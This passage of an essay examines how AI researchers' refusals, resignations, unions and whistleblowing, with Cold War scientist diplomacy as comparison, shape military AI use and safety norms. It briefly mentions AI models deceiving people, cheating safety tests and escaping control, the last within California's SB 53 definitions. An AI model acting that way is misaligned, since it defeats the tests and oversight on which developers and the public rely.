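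Anthropic's refusal withdrew the work of its whole staff, so no colleague could quietly take over. The military still got AI from other companies. The Pentagon may have faced some months of disruption and lost whatever advantage Claude had over its replacements, but nobody outside has measured either. The government didn't give up Anthropic's best work entirely, since the National Security Agency reportedly went on to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

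The designation also makes it less likely that another company will refuse. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. A refusal would work only if almost every supplier took part. If each of eight companies independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse is 1 in 256. At 90 percent each, the chance is 43 percent.

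In March, a group of employees at rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At least one senior employee left OpenAI over its military deal. Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said he would renegotiate parts of it. The protest seems to have won better terms, but OpenAI still supplied the military.

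### Google's researchers in 2026

A company's refusal is different from its researchers' refusal. Anthropic's management decided to refuse, and there is no public evidence of how many staff would have refused if management had agreed. At Google, management agreed and many researchers objected.

In April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They pointed out that Google could not monitor its AI on isolated classified networks (The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). Google signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway. Under its terms, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording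 doesn't bind the Pentagon. A lawyer who studied the terms said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that hindered the government.

About a thousand of Google's roughly 190,000 employees eventually signed the letter. That is about half of one percent, compared with nearly 5 percent in the protest over Maven, though the 2026 signers included many of the AI researchers who would be hardest to replace. Google also had less reason to fear losing them to a competitor that had refused such terms, because most of its competitors had accepted similar ones.

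In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner describes how he tried to stop the deal by lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and then writing to the chief executive. Dean had signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but Google still signed the deal. A Google director resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and the engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several more who had left or were leaving. None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

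People who resign can't take back the work they have done. An engineer who leaves DeepMind stops improving the next Gemini model, but the Pentagon can keep using the current one, which she helped build. The Chicago scientists had the same problem in July 1945, because they had already helped build the atomic bomb.

DeepMind's staff in London are trying to unionise. In May they asked Google to recognise two unions, and Google declined but offered talks. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that 1,200 employees would vote soon, and that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. A recognised union could make refusal safer for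 each member and so raise the number who refuse. It would have no power over Google's engineers in California, who could take on the projects that London staff refused.

### What AI researchers say about military work

Two older surveys suggest that researchers' opposition depends heavily on the kind of military work. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how far they supported or opposed other researchers working on various military uses of AI. They received 524 replies, a 17 percent response rate. About 58 percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with about 6 percent for military logistics.

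Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies at around the same time. More than three quarters were positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, and they were more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work. CSET's respondents may have been less opposed to the military than the conference authors, but the wording alone could explain most of the difference, because the conference authors were asked about "lethal autonomous weapons," while "Defense Department projects" can include hospital software.

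Both surveys had low response rates and took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before language models were useful to armies. They also measured opinions, which people could express without risk. The Google petitions are better evidence of what people will do, since signing carries some risk, but they show only the minimum number who object. The surveys suggest that opposition would be strongest in the areas covered by the two limits Anthropic defended, at least for autonomous weapons. If a government asked only for help with logistics, very few researchers would probably refuse.

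### Refusal in China

There is no known Chinese equivalent of the Maven letter. Many Chinese researchers surely support their armed forces, but the lack of a known letter is weak evidence of this, because an objector in China risks much more. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and China has no independent unions.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 researchers object to military work. If each objector has a one-in-ten chance of speaking out, about 30 will do so, and complete silence would be strong evidence against there being 300 objectors. If the chance is one in 10,000, the probability that nobody speaks out is 97 percent, so silence is almost as likely with 300 objectors as with none.

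Chinese software workers do protest about subjects safer than weapons. In 2019 they started a campaign on the code-sharing site GitHub against working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, and it quickly became one of the most popular projects on the site. They know how to organise, so fear may explain the absence of a similar campaign about weapons better than agreement with the work does.

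Refusal might also take forms that outsiders can't see. A researcher could take a job at a games company, work slowly on a military project, or tell officials that something is harder than it is. Pyotr Kapitsa got himself released from Stalin's bomb project, but the public learned the details only when his letters were published in the 1980s. Evidence of similar refusals by researchers in Hangzhou may also emerge only later.

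Even if many researchers at Chinese AI companies refused to work for the state, their refusal might achieve little. Reuters reported in 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. Those models are open-weight, so the army's engineers can adapt them without the consent of DeepSeek's researchers.

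## How researchers' movement and dissent affect safety norms

Researchers who can't stop an employer or a government from building a powerful AI system may still get them to take more care. They can carry safety practices to a new employer, warn the public, or meet foreign colleagues and then persuade their own government. In each case the result depends on what other developers do, because a company that tests a model for two extra months mainly falls two months behind if its rivals don't do the same.

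### Leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic

A group led by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Several of the others had helped build GPT-3. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust, which in Hirschman's terms means choosing exit over voice.

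In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed dangerous abilities the company would test its models for, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards it would need before going further. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own.

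Safety-minded researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and on a favourable reading this spread safety norms because competitors copied the new company's safety policy. OpenAI did not need to hire anyone from Anthropic to do so, since its staff could read the policy on Anthropic's website. Departures from OpenAI may have mattered more because some of them led to the creation of independent testers. METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Anthropic, grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021.

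The unfavourable reading is that OpenAI lost its internal critics and gained a competitor. More critics left later. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks, and OpenAI dissolved his team. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who had left, told Fortune that August that about half of the staff working on long-term safety had gone. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's models now had days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. The loss of critics could explain this change, but so could fiercer competition. OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster.

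Even a very careful new competitor can make the release of a risky model more likely. In a hypothetical case, a company has built such a model and, because of its internal critics, has a 50 percent chance of holding it back. If the critics leave to start a second company, the first might have a 30 percent chance of holding back such a model and the second an 80 percent chance. If the two decide independently, the chance that both hold back is only 24 percent. The new company's example would have to raise the first company's chance to 62.5 percent, higher than before the critics left, to bring the combined chance back to 50 percent. The split does less harm if a third company would release a similar model anyway, and Google was already capable of doing so in 2021.

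Competition has put pressure on Anthropic too. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that stopping while others carried on would not make anyone safer.

The critics who left OpenAI in 2020 gave up more influence than Leike did, because the company was far smaller then and they included its head of research. By November 2023, even the board could not remove Sam Altman for good, so a few more critics on the staff would probably not have changed much.

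Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers bring safety practices with them when they change laboratories. A study could check whether a laboratory's published safety tests become more like a rival's after it hires safety researchers from that rival, using laboratories that hired none as a comparison. It could include OpenAI, which recruited its head of preparedness, who oversees such tests, from Anthropic in early 2026. For now, the direct evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and in the best known of them the practice could have spread through a published document instead.

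### The right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to let staff report risks anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

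Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Hirschman's argument that easy exit weakens voice doesn't quite fit this case, because the OpenAI signers who gave their names did so only after leaving. But former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the public also needs to hear from current ones.

California gave some whistleblowers at AI companies protection in September 2025, when it passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls these protections a partial success. Any employee of a frontier developer can now tell the authorities that the company has broken the law's safety rules, for example by failing to report a serious incident within 15 days. The largest developers also break the rules if they mislead the public about a model's catastrophic risks.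 Staff whose job is to assess or manage serious incidents can report a danger even if it breaks no law.

That danger has to be a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It also has to come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control. A cyberattack that a person orders the model to carry out doesn't count, however large. An engineer worried about a new kind of risk can rarely show that it meets this test, which LawAI fears will put people off reporting.

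SB 53 does not protect contractors, who often do safety testing for AI companies. An earlier version of the bill covered them, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the whistleblower could cost the company more.

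No employee is publicly known to have used the new protections, but it is hard to tell whether anyone has, because the California Legislature exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general's first yearly summary of these reports is due in 2027.

SB 53 protects only people employed under California law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors as well as employees. LawAI adds that it also protects whistleblowers' family members, which would be useful in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

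### Sakharov and the nuclear test ban

In a closed state, a worried scientist has to persuade officials because he can't warn the public through a free press. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried this for years. In 1958 he estimated the deaths from nuclear tests. He assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation can do harm, so a tiny risk to everyone on Earth adds up to many deaths over thousands of years. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he calculated that the radioactive carbon from a "clean" one-megaton bomb would kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. Including other kinds of fallout raised his estimate to about 10,000 victims per megaton.

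In July 1961 Sakharov asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume nuclear testing. Khrushchev answered that tests were necessary to show the United States that it could not intimidate the Soviet Union (von Hippel 2017). The tests that followed included the largest explosion in history, of 50 megatons or more. By Sakharov's figures, this one test will eventually injure or kill about half a million people, according to an editors' note to the English version of his *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions* (1958).

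Two years later Khrushchev agreed to a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Adamskii describes how he and other scientists at Sakharov's weapons laboratory had been pressing for such a treaty. In 1962 Sakharov took the idea to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons. A complete ban had been blocked because Washington wanted inspectors to look for hidden underground tests and Moscow feared that they would spy. Exempting underground tests avoided this dispute. An American who worked on test-ban policy at the time wrote in *Sakharov and the Nuclear Test Ban* that Sakharov had played a "major, perhaps crucial, role".

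But President Eisenhower had already proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, and Sakharov's medical argument was as good in 1961 as in 1963. The change came from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments. Sakharov and his colleagues seem to have pushed a workable proposal just when Khrushchev wanted one.

### Pugwash and missile defence

Soviet and American scientists had little chance to discuss nuclear strategy with one another until the Pugwash conferences began. The first conference, in 1957, brought together 22 scientists from ten countries in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had resigned from Los Alamos, helped organise it. British Pugwash (2025), a branch of the network, repeats a common view that the conferences laid the foundations for several major treaties. The best-studied of these is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty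 of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles.

American scientists had come to believe that missile defences would make both countries less safe. If a defence can stop half of an enemy's missiles, the enemy can build twice as many. Defences also make it more tempting to attack first in a crisis. If each side has 1,000 missiles, a defence that can stop 200 does little against a full attack. But if a surprise attack destroys 800 of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the same defence can stop the remaining 200.

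Several leading Soviet scientists doubted this argument when they first heard it. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. In 1972 the Soviet and American governments limited themselves to two defensive sites each.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea of arms control to an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about how something works and what should be done about it. In this account, American strategists, economists and physicists developed the theory, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and Soviet scientists then helped bring the norm to the Soviet Union.

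Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, drew on Soviet archives to argue in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that well-connected scientists brought such ideas to Soviet leaders. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, says the scientists got a hearing because they and their organisations had credibility.

Scientists' access to leaders could matter even more in the 1980s. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The following May, Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and agreed with an American environmental group to set up earthquake sensors around both countries' test sites. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan in July. Washington moved much more slowly, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a memoir by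 three physicists who took part. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop most tests, but this did not become law until October 1992.

In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) describes a related pattern within Russia, where activists had more freedom to promote their ideas after 1989 but less success in getting the government to adopt them. A highly centralised government is hard to reach, but a scientist who reaches its leader may not have to persuade many other people.

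### When governments listen

Sceptics reply that leaders took the scientists' advice when it suited them. Adler himself lists other reasons Soviet leaders wanted the 1972 agreements: the Americans were ahead in technology, a treaty would confirm the two countries' equal status, and it might free up money for civilian use.

Rani checked Evangelista's argument step by step in a case study for the Effective Altruism Forum. There is good evidence that American scientists changed some Soviet scientists' minds, but very little about what those scientists told their leaders. Soviet leaders may also have concluded that missile defence would never work, in which case they lost nothing by giving it up. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the scientists' arguments were needed. That gives roughly even odds that Pugwash was decisive. Rani chose this case because it looked like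 one of the greatest successes of unofficial diplomacy, so a typical conference must have had far less influence.

Governments also chose many of the people who went to the Pugwash conferences. The historian John Krige reviews new research on Pugwash in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). China picked its delegates for their political reliability, told them what to say and questioned them when they came home. It withdrew in 1964, the year it tested its first nuclear weapon. Krige doubts that Western delegates were truly independent either. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the American president, needed no instructions because he already held the views current in Washington.

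The sceptics also have a fair point about research on the end of the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex studies of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few thin ones on the country's economic troubles. Even so, a government's interests better explain why it wants an agreement than which one it signs. Soviet leaders who wanted to save money and improve relations had several ways to do so, and the scientists had made one of them familiar. Public pressure also helps. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

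### Chinese scientists and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent of Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* draws the same comparison. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the series in October 2023. The second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, recommended limits that AI developers should not cross. The statement from the fifth, in London in 2026, warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

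The Chinese participants have some influence at home. China set up its own AI safety institute in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Some prominent Chinese AI figures later attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction. Yao, one of the institute's leaders, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations.

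Chinese officials and state media also paid more attention to AI safety in 2026. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at a July conference in Shanghai on AI and its governance, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). In February the state-owned China Daily cited a national framework for AI safety and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. None of this proves that Chinese developers test their models more carefully. Nor does it prove that scientists' meetings abroad led to the increased attention, since the Chinese government has its own reasons to want AI that it can control.

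Official talks between the United States and China on AI have also resumed. CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, says experts have already discussed many of the technical questions at the Dialogues and similar meetings. It considers the main obstacle political, and suggests that neither side should impose new sanctions just before the two governments meet. If that is right, more meetings between scientists would add little until the governments want an agreement. The Pugwash meetings were limited in the same way before the Cuban missile crisis.

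There are no good figures on whether travel curbs and visa barriers have reduced contact between safety researchers. Yao and Zhang attended the London meeting, which Tsinghua reported in early June, weeks after the first reports of China's new travel approvals. A delegation from the Dialogues' organisers had visited Tsinghua in March. A Chinese-British research network on AI governance, AIR Net (2025), began work at the end of last year. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas.

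These examples mostly involve senior academics whom the Chinese government trusts, while the new curbs restrict company staff. A professor can bring home a general warning, but the engineers who train frontier models know which safety tests work and which ones a model can cheat. If the rules keep those engineers at home, the Dialogues could continue every year even as much of the practical exchange stops. But senior officials are more likely to listen to a trusted professor than to an engineer, as Gorbachev listened to Velikhov.

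Pugwash had to build its network from almost nothing, and 15 years passed between its first conference and the missile treaty. The Dialogues started with an advantage because Yao and Zhang already knew the Western side well. Yao had taught at Princeton and Zhang had spent many years at Microsoft before they moved to Tsinghua. The share of China's top AI graduates who go to America has fallen since 2019, so the next generation of Chinese scientists will probably include fewer people with such ties.
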